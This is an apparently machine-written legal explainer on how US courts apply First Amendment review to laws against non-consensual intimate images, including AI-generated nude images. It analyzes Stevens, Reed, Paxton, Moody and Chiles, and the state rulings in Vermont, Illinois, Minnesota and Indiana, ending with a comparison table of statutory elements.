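# Drafting Laws on AI-Generated Intimate Images That Survive Free Speech Review in the United States

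## What these laws punish and how American courts test limits on speech

Laws on non-consensual intimate images punish people who share a nude or sexual picture of someone without that person's consent. Nearly every US state has such a law, and Congress added a federal crime in 2025 with the Take It Down Act. The press long called them "revenge porn" laws, which is misleading because many offenders want money or an audience and have no grudge. Because these laws punish publication, defendants often argue that the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution, forbids the prosecution. Whether that defense works depends a good deal on how the legislature drafted the law.

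### Real and fabricated images

An authentic intimate image is a real photograph or recording of a person's nude body or sexual conduct. Typically, a partner who received it in confidence posts it after a breakup, or a thief copies it from a hacked account. A synthetic intimate image is a picture fabricated or altered to show a real person nude or engaged in sexual conduct, when no camera recorded such a scene. People made these by hand long before AI, but making a convincing one took skill and time.

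A nudification tool removes the need for either. The user uploads an ordinary photograph of a clothed person. The software identifies the area covered by clothing, and an image-generating model trained on many nude photographs fills it with skin and anatomy that match the pose, build and lighting. The face and background usually stay unchanged. Because the model generates the body, the picture reveals nothing about how the person really looks undressed, though a viewer may have no way of knowing that. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the operators of 16 such websites, which by that office's count had drawn more than 200 million visits in the first half of the year.

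### Is it speech?

A court reviewing one of these laws asks a fairly settled series of questions. It first asks whether the law restricts speech, and then whether that speech falls in a category the Constitution does not protect. If the speech is protected, the court asks whether the law singles it out for its content, and whether the state can justify the law under the test that answer calls for.

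The First Amendment restrains only government, so it applies when a state jails someone for posting nude pictures but not when a website deletes them under its own rules. Courts treat photographs and films as speech, just like words. A state might argue that it is punishing conduct, such as invasion of privacy or sexual abuse, that happens to involve a picture.

The Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) makes that reply hard to defend. Colorado had barred licensed counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity. Kaley Chiles, a counselor who only talks with her clients, sued, and Colorado argued that it was regulating treatment. The Court held, eight to one, that the law regulated speech as applied to her, even though the state called it a regulation of treatment. *Conversion Therapy Bans, as Applied to Talk Therapy, Regulate Speech* (2026),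 published on The Volokh Conspiracy, notes that the ban also covered physical measures such as electric shocks, but that did not help Colorado defend applying it to talk therapy.

Two exceptions remain. A state may punish speech that is integral to a separate crime, and it may regulate expressive conduct for reasons unrelated to the message. If a man threatens to release a picture unless his former partner pays him, the threat is part of the crime of extortion. If he simply posts the picture, the posting may not be part of any separate crime, and the harm comes from what the picture shows.

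### Unprotected categories

A state may ban some speech because of its content. The Supreme Court gave the usual list in *United States v. Stevens* (2010): obscenity, defamation, fraud, incitement and speech integral to criminal conduct. Child sexual abuse material is also included under *New York v. Ferber* (1982). A law limited to these categories would face little risk from a free speech challenge, but most intimate images fall outside them.

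Obscenity looks like the natural home for sexual pictures. The test comes from *Miller v. California* (1973), and a work is obscene only if it meets all of these conditions:

- the average person, applying contemporary community standards, would find that the work as a whole appeals to the prurient interest (roughly, a shameful or morbid interest in sex);
- the work depicts or describes, in a patently offensive way, sexual conduct that state law specifically defines;
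- the work as a whole lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

Many intimate images clearly fail the second condition. A picture of someone stepping out of the shower shows no sexual conduct, and the Supreme Court held in *Jenkins v. Georgia* (1974) that nudity alone does not make a work obscene. Explicit pictures are a closer call, but juries apply community standards, and communities have grown used to explicit material. More fundamentally, consent plays no part in the *Miller* test. Obscenity law protects the public from the picture, while the victim of an intimate-image offense needs protection from its publication. Whether a photograph is obscene does not depend on whether its subject sold it to a magazine or begged for its removal. Obscenity law will therefore cover only some of the most graphic images, both authentic and synthetic.

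Defamation law also fits poorly, because it requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation, made with some degree of fault. An authentic image is true, so defamation law does not cover it. A synthetic image that viewers take for real may well be defamatory, but one clearly labeled as synthetic may not be.

Laws against child sexual abuse material do not have to meet the *Miller* test. In *Ferber*, the Court let New York ban the distribution of sexual performances by children even where the material was not obscene, largely because the trade depends on abusing the children shown. That reasoning covers only people under 18, and in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002) the Court declined to extend it to images of wholly invented children.

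### Why courts rarely add a category

*Stevens* is the main obstacle to courts declaring non-consensual intimate images a new category of unprotected speech. In 1999 Congress made it a crime to create, sell or possess depictions of animal cruelty for commercial gain. It was concerned about "crush videos", in which people torture small animals to death for viewers with a particular sexual fetish. Prosecutors then used the law against Robert Stevens, who sold films of pit bulls fighting, and a court sentenced him to 37 months in prison.

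The government asked the justices to treat depictions of animal cruelty as unprotected, and proposed that courts decide such questions by weighing the value of a class of speech against its harm to society. Chief Justice Roberts called that proposal "startling and dangerous", in a passage quoted in Reason's *The Supreme Court's 'Robustly Libertarian View' of Free Speech*. In his view, the American people already did that weighing when they adopted the First Amendment, so courts should ask whether the country has a long tradition of leaving a kind of speech unprotected. America had punished cruelty to animals since colonial times, but Roberts found no such tradition of punishing depictions of it.

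The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *United States v. Stevens* (2010) argued that the decision makes it harder for courts to take account of social harms as circumstances change. Dorf on Law's *Of Flags and Kittens* (2010) argued that the majority failed to explain why *Ferber* did not control. Both times, the government had evidence that the people who commit the underlying cruelty are hard to catch, so punishing sellers is the practical way to stop it. The Court had reasoned that *Ferber* involved a market inseparable from the crime of abusing children, and so already belonged to an old category of unprotected speech.

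The critics have not prevailed. In *Chiles*, Colorado pointed to several traditions at once (medical licensing, informed consent, malpractice suits), and the Court refused to merge them into one broader category of less protected speech. It also gave little weight to a history of licensing counselors that began only in 1976. A state that combined obscenity, defamation and privacy law to argue for a category of "intimate image abuse" would face the same objection, and its history would also be short, since almost all intimate-image statutes date from 2013 or later. The better historical argument probably relies on privacy law alone, since American courts have let people sue over the exposure of their private lives for more than a century. But the Supreme Court has never listed such exposure among the unprotected categories.

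### Content and the levels of scrutiny

If the speech is protected, the next question is whether the law is content-based, meaning that it applies to speech because of what the speech says or shows. The leading case, *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015), concerned an Arizona town's sign code. The town let "ideological" signs grow to 20 square feet and stay up indefinitely, but limited signs directing people to an event to six square feet, and to the period from 12 hours before the event until one hour after. A small church with no building broke these limits with the signs it put up every Saturday to tell people where Sunday's service would be. The Supreme Court held that the code was content-based because an official had to look at a sign's message to know which rule applied. The town's innocent motives made no difference. Even a law that is neutral on its face is content-based if the government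 adopted it because it disagreed with a message, or cannot justify it without referring to content.

Some justices wanted a less mechanical rule. Justice Breyer would have treated content discrimination as a rule of thumb, and Justice Kagan would have reserved the strictest test for cases where the government's purpose might be illegitimate, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *Reed v. Town of Gilbert*. Under the majority's rule, a statute about nude pictures looks content-based on its face. States respond that the offense depends on the lack of consent and the breach of privacy, regardless of the picture's message. State high courts have split over that argument.

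The classification matters because it selects the test.

| Test | Where it applies | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | Content-based laws on protected speech | The state must prove that the law serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means |
| Intermediate scrutiny | Content-neutral laws, and laws that burden protected speech only incidentally | The law must advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech, without burdening substantially more speech than necessary |
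| Rational basis | Laws confined to unprotected speech | Some conceivable set of facts must supply a reason for the law |

The boundaries are less clear than they appear in the table. For laws that mainly regulate conduct and only incidentally burden speech, the justices have sometimes applied intermediate scrutiny and sometimes something close to rational basis, as the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Upholds State Age-Verification Requirement for Certain Websites* (2025) notes.

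### What *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* changed

The choice of test can determine whether a law survives, as the Supreme Court's most recent ruling on the test for sexual material shows. Texas required commercial websites to verify that visitors are adults if more than a third of their content is sexual material harmful to minors. Violations cost up to $10,000 a day, plus up to $250,000 if a minor gained access. When the pornography industry challenged the law, the trial court applied strict scrutiny and blocked it, because Texas could have encouraged parents to install filters instead. The federal appeals court applied rational basis review and let the law stand. In *Free Speech Coalition, Inc. v. Paxton* (2025), the Supreme Court applied intermediate scrutiny and upheld the law by six votes to three.

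Justice Thomas's majority opinion reasons that some sexual speech is obscene for children but not for adults, and that states may keep children from it by ordinary means such as age checks. Adults have a right to see this material but not to avoid proving their age, so he considered the burden on them incidental. He compared the law to the ban on destroying draft cards, which the Court upheld in 1968 even though it stopped protesters from burning theirs. Justice Kagan, in dissent, answered that a law that defines speech by its content and burdens adults' access to it regulates speech directly. She thought the Texas law might well have passed strict scrutiny, but that the Court should have applied that test. The free speech group FIRE, in *Supreme Court case upholding age-verification for online adult content*, criticized the majority for creating a class of "partially protected speech" with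 weaker safeguards.

States defending intimate-image laws can use only some of this reasoning. The Texas law let adults see everything once they had shown identification, whereas an intimate-image law forbids publication outright. The majority agreed with the dissent that bans and burdens on fully protected speech face the same test. A state would therefore have to show first that intimate images shared without consent are at least partly unprotected, which brings back the question of tradition from *Stevens*. It could cite the majority's remark that strict scrutiny does not suit laws that are traditional, widespread and uncontroversial, but intimate-image laws, though widespread, are not old.

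*Paxton* also made losing that argument more damaging. Thomas wrote that strict scrutiny works only if it is nearly always fatal to a law, and he identified only one free speech case in which the Court had upheld a law under that test, a 2010 decision on aid to foreign terrorist organizations. Several state high courts have found that laws on authentic images pass strict scrutiny. Challengers can now quote the majority's description of the test to dispute those rulings.

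### Attacking a whole law

A defendant can argue that a law is unconstitutional as applied to what he did. If he wins, the law remains in force for everyone else. He can also bring a facial challenge, which seeks to strike the law down altogether. Outside free speech cases, a facial challenge usually fails if the law has a substantial number of valid uses. In free speech cases, the overbreadth rule is more generous to challengers. It allows a court to strike down a law that prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to the law's valid uses. Even a defendant whom the state could have punished under a narrower law can benefit from this rule, because it is meant to protect other people who might otherwise stay silent for fear of punishment.

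Stevens won this way. The 1999 law covered any depiction of an animal being wounded or killed if the act was illegal where someone sold the picture. Hunting is illegal in Washington, DC, so selling a hunting magazine there could be a federal crime. The law exempted works of "serious" value, but the Court pointed out that most speech has no serious value and the First Amendment protects it anyway. The Court refused to rely on the government's promise to prosecute only extreme cases. It also refused to adopt a narrowing construction, which reads a law in a limited sense to avoid a constitutional problem, because the law's wording did not allow one. The justices left open whether a law confined to crush videos would be valid, and Congress passed a much narrower law later that year.

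Since then the Court has made facial challenges harder to win. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to limit how large platforms remove or rank their users' posts, and the trade association NetChoice challenged both on their face. The arguments focused on Facebook's News Feed and YouTube's homepage. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because neither the parties nor the lower courts had worked out whether the laws also covered services such as Gmail's filters or Venmo's payments. A court must now determine everything a law covers, decide which applications violate the First Amendment, and weigh those against the rest. Following that instruction, the Fifth Circuit (2025) lifted an order blocking a Mississippi law on minors' use of social media because the trial judge had not done this analysis. *Moody* protects an intimate-image law with a substantial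 core of valid uses from an early challenge based on a few unusual hypotheticals, but it does much less for a law whose text covers a great deal of innocent speech.

A law is also void for vagueness if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it gives police and prosecutors so little guidance that they can enforce it as they please. Courts apply this test more strictly when a law affects speech. For example, the Communications Decency Act of 1996 made it a crime to send minors "indecent" or "patently offensive" messages online but defined neither term. The Court struck those provisions down in *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), concerned that the terms were unclear and could cover a large amount of valuable material.

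### A one-sentence statute, step by step

Suppose a legislature bans posting a nude image of another person without consent. Posting an image is speech, so the First Amendment applies. The state could not defend the law as a ban on only unprotected speech. The law would cover some obscene pictures and some child sexual abuse material, but also medical illustrations, pictures of cyclists on a public naked bike ride, and news photographs of the naked prisoners at Abu Ghraib, whose consent no editor could have obtained.

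The word "nude" makes the law content-based on its face, since a police officer has to look at what the picture shows. Unless the court accepts the privacy argument, it will apply strict scrutiny. The state's interest in protecting people from sexual exposure may well be compelling, but the law fails because it is not narrowly tailored. A legislature could easily write a less restrictive law that covers only images their subjects reasonably expected to stay private, exempts matters of public concern, and requires that the person posting knew, or ignored an obvious risk, that the subject had not agreed. Under the one-sentence version, a woman who reposts a picture she believes to be of a paid model has committed the offense.

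A man prosecuted under this statute for posting his former wife's private pictures to humiliate her would have a weak as-applied challenge, because a careful statute could punish exactly what he did. His overbreadth challenge would be much stronger. Under *Moody*, he must compare the law's unconstitutional applications with its constitutional ones, and he can do most of that from the text. The state will ask for a narrowing construction, and a state court has more freedom than a federal one to read its own legislature's words narrowly. But this statute's text gives very little support for such a reading. The court itself would have to add the exceptions and the requirements for expectation of privacy and state of mind, which comes close to the rewriting that the justices declined to do in *Stevens*.

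The wording is vague as well. "Post" might include a private message to one friend, and "consent" might mean consent to the photograph or to its publication. The phrase "image of another" causes the most trouble for synthetic images. If a nudification tool puts an invented body under a real woman's face, the defendant can argue that the nude image is not of her. If the court holds that her face is enough, the same phrase also covers a crude cartoon of a naked senator.

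## How courts ruled on laws against sharing real intimate images

In 2014 Arizona enacted a law similar to that one-sentence statute. The law made it a felony to disclose a picture of someone nude or engaged in sexual activity if the person disclosing it knew, or should have known, that the subject had not agreed to the disclosure. It had exceptions for police work, medical treatment and people who had chosen to expose themselves in public or commercial settings, but none for news or art. Prosecutors did not have to prove that the picture was private, that the defendant intended harm or that anyone was harmed.

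A group of booksellers, publishers and photographers, led by the Tucson shop Antigone Books, sued in federal court that September because they feared prosecution over photography books and news pictures. The state soon agreed not to enforce the law, and a settlement in July 2015 made that permanent. No judge decided whether the law was constitutional, so the case set no precedent. The lawsuit did influence the legislature, which passed a replacement in 2016 requiring proof of intent to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce the person shown.

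Defendants who challenged more carefully written laws have mostly lost. In *People v. Iniguez* (2016), a California appellate panel upheld the conviction of a man who posted a topless picture of his former girlfriend on her employer's Facebook page. California then required proof that the defendant intended to cause serious emotional distress and that the victim suffered it, and the panel thought the state had a compelling need to stop people from intentionally causing such distress. Wisconsin's statute requires neither, but the state's Court of Appeals upheld it in *State v. Culver* (2018), reasoning in part that the law covers only private pictures. Neither court was its state's highest, so few other judges had to follow these rulings. Between 2018 and 2022, four state supreme courts took up the question.

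### Four prosecutions

The Vermont case began in October 2015, when a woman sent nude pictures of herself over Facebook Messenger to Anthony Coon, a man she had dated. Rebekah VanBuren, who called herself Coon's girlfriend, got into his account through a password saved on her phone. She posted the pictures on his public page and tagged the woman, which could show them to the woman's friends too. According to the opinions in Justia's *Vermont v. VanBuren*, she told the woman she would ruin her and contact her employer, a child-care facility. VanBuren later asked a police officer whether he thought the woman had "learned her lesson".

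Vermont's statute has more elements than the other three. The image must show someone identifiable, either naked or taking part in a sexual act. The defendant must knowingly disclose it without that person's consent, and must mean to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce them. The disclosure must also be one that would cause a reasonable person physical injury, financial injury or serious distress. The maximum sentence is two years, or five if the defendant disclosed the image for profit.

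Bethany Austin, the defendant in the Illinois case *People v. Austin* (2019), had a more sympathetic story. She and her fiancé, Matthew, shared an iCloud account, so his text messages appeared on her iPad, including some with nude photographs from a neighbor. After the couple split up, Matthew told family and friends that Austin was crazy and no longer cooked or did chores. She wrote a letter giving her own account and attached four of the photographs and copies of the messages. Matthew's cousin received the letter and told Matthew, who went to the police.

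Illinois charged her with a felony that carries one to three years in prison. The statute applies to anyone who intentionally disseminates an image of an identifiable adult who is engaged in a sexual act or whose intimate parts are exposed. The defendant must have obtained the image in circumstances in which a reasonable person would understand that it was to stay private, and must have known or had reason to know that the subject had not agreed to its dissemination. The state does not have to prove that the defendant meant to hurt anyone or that any harm resulted.

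*State of Minnesota v. Michael Anthony Casillas* (2020) concerned a man who used a former girlfriend's television login to get into her other accounts. He found a photograph and a video of her having sex with another man, and threatened to release them from disguised email accounts. She warned him that this was a crime. He sent the video to 44 people and posted it online, and the trial court sentenced him to 23 months in prison. Minnesota's statute resembles the one in Illinois. It punishes intentionally sharing a sexual image of an identifiable person when the defendant knew or reasonably should have known that the person did not consent and had a reasonable expectation of privacy when the image was made or obtained. The basic offense is a gross misdemeanor, but any of seven aggravating factors can make it a felony. Prosecutors relied on intent to harass.

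In *State of Indiana v. Conner Katz* (2022), Indiana charged a college student with a misdemeanor under a statute that covers anyone who distributes an intimate image when he knows, or reasonably should know, that the person in it does not consent. Katz had secretly filmed his girlfriend performing oral sex on him and sent the video to an ex-girlfriend on Snapchat. After the ex-girlfriend told her, Katz apologized by text and admitted that he should not have sent it.

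Under Indiana's definition, a picture counts as an intimate image only if the subject took it and gave or sent it directly to the defendant, or the defendant took it in the subject's physical presence. The law therefore does not cover strangers who repost a picture. It probably also would not have covered the defendants in the other three cases, since VanBuren and Casillas took their images from other people's accounts and Austin's arrived by automatic syncing.

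### No new unprotected category

All four states lost their first argument, that the First Amendment does not protect these images at all. The Vermont court came closest to accepting it. Justice Robinson's majority opinion called nonconsensual pornography a strong candidate for exclusion because American courts have long protected the privacy of ordinary people in matters of no public interest. She traced that tradition to an 1890 article by Samuel Warren and Louis Brandeis, who were worried about the new portable cameras. In contrast, there was no tradition of banning depictions of animal cruelty, which had decided *Stevens*. But the US Supreme Court had rejected several proposed categories in a row, and the Vermont court declined to predict that it would accept this one.

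Minnesota argued that its statute fit within existing categories of unprotected speech: obscenity, speech integral to crime and child sexual abuse material. That argument works only if everything the law punishes falls into one of them. The Minnesota Supreme Court gave the example of a man who shares a picture of his wife breastfeeding, against her wishes, in which part of her nipple shows. The statute may cover the picture, but the picture would not be obscene. Indiana suggested a new category but offered no history to support it.

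The privacy tradition was not enough to take these images outside the First Amendment, but it helped persuade three of the courts that the state has a compelling interest in suppressing the images.

### Which test applies

Unlike the other courts, the Illinois court applied intermediate scrutiny. Both sides had assumed in their arguments that strict scrutiny applied, but five of the seven justices disagreed, for two independent reasons.

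The Illinois Supreme Court first found that the statute is content-neutral. The majority reasoned that the same photograph is legal if its subject agrees to its release, so the crime depends on how the defendant obtained and published the image. The court relied on *City of Renton v. Playtime Theatres* (1986), in which the US Supreme Court treated zoning rules for adult cinemas as neutral because the city was concerned about the surrounding neighborhood, not the films. It also compared the statute to laws protecting medical records, biometric data and Social Security numbers, and warned that striking it down would cast doubt on all of them.

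Indiana made the same argument two years later, and its Supreme Court rejected it. The court relied on *Reed*, the church sign case, in which a town's innocent motives did not save a code that was content-based on its face. Indiana's statute is also content-based on its face, because it applies only to pictures of sexual activity and nudity. This is the better reading of *Reed*. The comparison with the adult cinemas in *Renton* is also weak, because the victim of an intimate-image offense suffers when people see the picture, whereas the city in *Renton* was concerned with what happened in the surrounding streets.

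The Illinois majority's second reason for applying intermediate scrutiny, that the law covers only speech on purely private matters, is harder to dismiss. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), the US Supreme Court wrote that the First Amendment often protects such speech less rigorously. Vermont's court considered the same passage but declined to apply intermediate scrutiny, because the US Supreme Court has never adopted it for content-based laws on private speech. The Vermont court added in a footnote that strict and intermediate scrutiny might not differ much in practice here. The precedents do not settle the question, because the remark about private speech did not decide *Snyder*, which the speakers won, and the older decision it quotes concerned damages for a false credit report.

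Vermont's court applied strict scrutiny, as Indiana's did later. Minnesota's court declined to say whether its law is content-based, since it thought the law would pass either way. *When Free Speech and Privacy Collide*, a student note in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that strict scrutiny suits these laws badly. It prefers a balancing test associated with Justice Breyer, which would let a court consider that victims may stop expressing themselves in private if anyone can publish the result. The Illinois majority made a similar point, writing that the victim in its case had a First Amendment interest of her own in her private messages.

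### The state's interest

Strict scrutiny requires a compelling government interest, and the three courts that applied or assumed that standard found one without much trouble. Katz conceded the point. The Vermont opinion gave the fullest argument, most of which the Indiana court adopted. It reasoned that speech on purely private matters gets less First Amendment protection, that the harm is severe and well documented, including lost jobs, threats and suicides, and that governments already punish the disclosure of other private facts without much constitutional controversy. A doctor who reveals a patient's records, for example, can face a $50,000 fine and a year in prison, and it is hard to see why nude photographs should get less protection than medical records.

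Some of the evidence was weaker than the conclusion it supported. The courts relied heavily on surveys, such as a 2016 study in which 4 percent of American internet users said that someone had posted an explicit image of them without consent or had threatened to. Only about half of that group said an image had been posted. That is still millions of people, and no majority or dissenting opinion doubted that the harm was real.

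Justice Skoglund, the only dissenter in the Vermont case, accepted that the pictures did not involve matters of public concern and could cause extreme distress, but she did not think the state should protect people from "their own folly" at the expense of free speech. No other judge in the four cases adopted that position. The Illinois majority rejected a similar argument from Austin as an attempt to blame the victim.

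### What made the laws narrow enough

The four courts cited many of the same features in upholding these laws. All four relied on precise definitions of the images covered and on the requirement that the subject did not consent and that the defendant knew or should have known this. Vermont's court went furthest, reading "knowingly" to require actual knowledge that the subject had not consented. Each law was also limited in some way to private images and included a list of exceptions. The Vermont, Illinois and Minnesota courts mentioned that the person must be identifiable. Indiana's court did not, although Katz argued that nobody could recognize his girlfriend in the video. It left the question of what the video showed to the jury.

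The exceptions vary more. Vermont exempts disclosures in the public interest and material that is a matter of public concern. Illinois exempts dissemination that serves a "lawful public purpose". Minnesota's seven exemptions include medical treatment, scientific research, education, images from commercial settings and matters of public interest. During the Minnesota appeal, the American Booksellers Association and several publishing and press groups filed a brief. One of their lawyers, Raleigh Levine, told The Washington Times (2020) that the law covered far too much speech that did not cause the harms of true revenge porn. The court thought the exemptions resolved this problem. For example, a photojournalist who publishes pictures of a battle or a natural disaster is plainly dealing with a matter of public interest.

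Indiana has no such exception. Its law exempts only reports of a possible crime, criminal investigations, court orders and storage in a password-protected backup. Katz argued that the person who gave the media explicit photographs of Anthony Weiner, a disgraced politician, could be guilty under it. The Indiana court found that example persuasive but said the right response would be an as-applied challenge by whoever released such pictures, rather than striking down the statute. Omitting the exception is risky for a legislature, because the court accepted the omission only because the rest of the law was so narrow. In particular, the law covers only people who took the image themselves or got it directly from its subject.

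The trial judge in *Austin* struck down the Illinois law partly because of hypothetical cases, which the state supreme court then answered. The law's definition of sexual activity included "bondage", which the judge thought might cover news photographs of prisoners or posters of escape artists. The supreme court read the word in its sexual sense. The judge also imagined a family finding nude sketches of a grandmother after her death. The majority replied that the law protects the living, and that an artist's model normally expects other people to see the work. Most legislatures would do better to write these limits into the text than to hope a court will supply them.

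Every defendant argued, in some form, that the state could have relied on civil lawsuits. Strict scrutiny requires the least restrictive means, and this argument had persuaded the trial judge in Vermont. The appeals courts answered it in different ways. Vermont's relied on *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), in which the US Supreme Court observed that the fear of large damages can silence people more effectively than the fear of prosecution. On that view, a civil remedy is not necessarily the milder one. Illinois's court wrote that lawsuits are expensive, rarely get the images removed and often end in a judgment that the defendant cannot pay. Minnesota's added that a lawsuit may publicize the victim's name. Indiana's cited a 2017 survey in which people who admitted sharing such images said that sex offender registration, prison and knowing that it was a felony would have been most likely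 to stop them. People are not very reliable about what would have deterred them, but the survey is at least evidence on whether a less restrictive remedy would work as well.

The courts agreed less about motive and harm. Vermont's court counted two elements in the law's favor, intent to harm and objective harm, but did not decide whether the Constitution requires intent to harm. The basic offenses in Illinois, Minnesota and Indiana require neither element. Texas's highest criminal court also upheld that state's law in 2021, overturning a 2018 ruling (The Texas Tribune, 2021).

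### Justice Garman's dissent

Two of the seven Illinois justices would have struck the law down. Justice Garman, joined by Justice Theis, argued that strict scrutiny applies because the law depends on the content of the picture. Circulating an unflattering photograph of a clothed man is legal, even if the person sharing it knows that he wanted it kept private and had not agreed to its release. If the only difference is that the man is naked, sharing the photograph may be a felony. She also rejected the majority's description of the statute as a privacy regulation, since it defines a crime.

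She assumed that the state's interest was compelling but argued that the law was too broad to serve it. She compared it with Vermont's statute, which that state's court had upheld and which had what the court called a rigorous intent element. In Illinois, she wrote, someone who opens a text message and lets whoever is sitting nearby see the picture in it could face a felony charge. At oral argument, the justices had asked the state about a person who receives an unsolicited nude photograph from someone they went on a date with and shows it to a friend, saying, "look what this person sent me." The state conceded that this was a felony if the recipient knew or should have known that the photograph was meant to stay private.

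She also thought the majority had excused the state from its burden of proof. Under strict scrutiny, the government must show that less restrictive alternatives would fail. The majority cited law review articles on the weakness of civil suits, but she found nothing in the record, such as legislative findings, to establish that weakness.

Her argument about the test has held up well, but her argument about the result has not. The Indiana court reached the same conclusion about the test, which is the more natural one after *Reed*. Minnesota's court assumed that strict scrutiny applies and unanimously upheld a statute with no harm requirement and, for the basic offense, no malice requirement (Associated Press, 2020). Indiana's justices also unanimously upheld a law with neither element.

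The Minnesota court used a similar date as an example. A man sends a woman a nude photograph and asks her not to share it, and she shares it. The court agreed that the photograph is protected speech and that sharing it is a crime under the statute. It still upheld the law and declined to do a separate overbreadth analysis, reasoning that a law that survives strict scrutiny must be constitutional in all its applications. That is a strong claim about a statute that covers cases like this one. The Indiana court agreed that a separate analysis is redundant but left room for as-applied challenges, which seems wiser. Garman's hypothetical remains the best case for such a challenge, because a person who shows a friend an unwanted picture is partly describing something that happened to her.

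### Why Vermont's prosecution failed

VanBuren lost her constitutional challenge in 2018 by four votes to one, but she won her case in 2019 because of the limit the court had placed on the statute to uphold it.

Vermont's law exempts images of voluntary nudity in a public or commercial setting, and also in any "place where a person does not have a reasonable expectation of privacy". Because that wording concerns where the nudity happened, the law as written would still protect a picture that someone took in her bedroom and then pinned up in a public park. The court saw no good reason for the state to protect such a picture, so it adopted a narrowing construction that also excludes images the subject herself distributed in a way that undermines any reasonable expectation of privacy. Before sending the case back, it asked both sides how the statute applied to VanBuren.

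The court held that the expectation of privacy is an element of the offense, not a defense, and that the state had not shown it could prove it. For the purposes of the motion to dismiss, the state had agreed that the woman and Coon were not in a relationship when she sent him the pictures. It had no evidence that he had promised to keep them private or that she had asked him to. It had also admitted in its brief that it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably expect privacy in pictures sent to a stranger, and the court found nothing in the record to distinguish Coon from a stranger. Justice Skoglund, who had dissented from the court's earlier decision, concurred.

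The outcome is odd because the woman had not sent the pictures to VanBuren, who got them by going into someone else's private messages without permission. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Vermont Supreme Court Reads Revenge Porn Law Narrowly* illustrates the result with a hypothetical in which Alice sends a nude picture to her ex, Bob, and Bob's new girlfriend, Carol, gets hold of it and posts it. Carol is not guilty because of how things stood between Alice and Bob. A post on Eric Goldman's blog, *Vermont Supreme Court Dismisses Nonconsensual Pornography Prosecution* (2019), asked whether the ruling creates something like the third-party doctrine in police search law, under which people lose constitutional protection for information once they give it to anyone else.

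The *Harvard Law Review*'s comment on *State v. VanBuren* (2020) criticized the ruling on textual and practical grounds. In the statute, "in a place" describes the nudity, but the court had to read it as describing the image as well. It then replaced "place" with "manner", because an image sent through Facebook has no obvious place. The practical problem is that people often send such pictures while flirting or cheating, when neither of them could say whether they are in a relationship, and a court that has to decide may fall back on its own views of what counts as one. Relationships are also a poor measure of privacy, because a person can have good reason to keep her sexual life separate from her job whether or not she is dating the man she sent a picture to.

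Illinois words the element differently. Its statute applies when a reasonable person who obtained the image in the defendant's circumstances would have understood that it was private. The trial judge in *Austin* had reasoned much as VanBuren did, that a woman who texts a nude selfie to her boyfriend gives up her privacy by sending it to a third party. The Illinois Supreme Court disagreed because the boyfriend is the second party. It also refused to require the sender to obtain a promise of secrecy, which would bring the formalities of a commercial contract into intimate life. VanBuren would have had a much weaker defense under the Illinois wording, since anyone who uses a saved password to read another person's messages can guess that the pictures in them are private. Both versions satisfied the courts that reviewed them. The Illinois version is easier for prosecutors to prove and leaves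 fewer victims unprotected, though it has passed only intermediate scrutiny. Minnesota's law, which also depends on what the defendant knew or should have known about the subject's privacy, has passed strict scrutiny.

### The record since 2022

The US Supreme Court refused to hear Austin's appeal in 2020 and Casillas's in 2021. The refusals left the state decisions in place, but they were not rulings on the laws, and the justices gave no reasons. By the Indiana court's count in January 2022, 48 states had criminal laws of this kind, and no decision striking one down had survived appeal.

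The Vermont Supreme Court's holding in *State v. VanBuren* (2019) remains in force, but the same court declined to extend it in *Morton v. Young* in May 2023. The legal database Westlaw therefore marks *VanBuren* with a caution.

The larger changes have come from US Supreme Court cases about other subjects. *Moody* (2024) helps the states because it requires anyone seeking to strike down a whole statute on free speech grounds to show that its invalid uses substantially outweigh its valid ones, and most uses of these statutes are valid. *Chiles* (2026) weakens the first half of the Illinois reasoning. The Court did not let Colorado classify talk as treatment, so it is unlikely to let Illinois classify a ban on sharing nude pictures as a rule about how people obtain them.

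*Paxton* (2025) raises the most serious doubt about the Vermont, Minnesota and Indiana decisions. In it, Justice Thomas counted only one free speech case in which a law had survived strict scrutiny, the decision on aid to terrorist organizations. Minnesota's court acknowledged that content-based laws rarely survive, but cited two other cases in which they had, a 1992 ruling on campaigning near polling places and a 2015 ruling on judicial candidates who ask for donations. Indiana's court cited the 2015 ruling along with the case Thomas counted. Defendants could therefore argue that the state courts applied strict scrutiny too loosely. The states' best reply is probably the remark in *Paxton* about traditional and uncontroversial laws, since Vermont's court made a similar argument when it compared these laws with medical and financial privacy protections. Still, a legislature drafting a statute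 should assume that a federal court may be stricter than the four state courts and may question whether their reasoning applies to synthetic images.

### The elements side by side

The table compares the four statutes with the Arizona law that the state abandoned. The state of mind column leaves out a requirement they all share, that the disclosure itself be deliberate.

| Law and case | State of mind | Proof of harm | Expectation of privacy | Exceptions | Outcome |
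|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona's 2014 law (Antigone Books suit) | Knew or should have known of no consent | None | None | Police work, medical treatment, voluntary exposure in public or commercial settings | State gave up enforcement in a 2015 settlement, with no ruling on the merits |
| Vermont, *VanBuren* (2018, 2019) | Knew of no consent, and intended to harm, harass, intimidate, threaten or coerce | Disclosure would harm a reasonable person | Element the state must prove; depends on how the subject shared the image | Public interest, public concern, public or commercial settings, online services | Upheld 4–1 under strict scrutiny; charge dismissed |
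| Illinois, *Austin* (2019) | Knew or should have known of no consent | None; the court presumed harm | Reasonable person would understand that the image was to stay private | Criminal investigations, reports of unlawful conduct, public or commercial settings, lawful public purpose | Upheld 5–2 under intermediate scrutiny; case sent back to the trial court |
| Minnesota, *Casillas* (2020) | Knew or should have known of no consent; intent to harass makes it a felony | None | Defendant knew or should have known that the subject expected privacy | Seven, including public interest, commercial images, medicine, research and education | Upheld unanimously, assuming strict scrutiny; remaining issues sent back to the appeals court |
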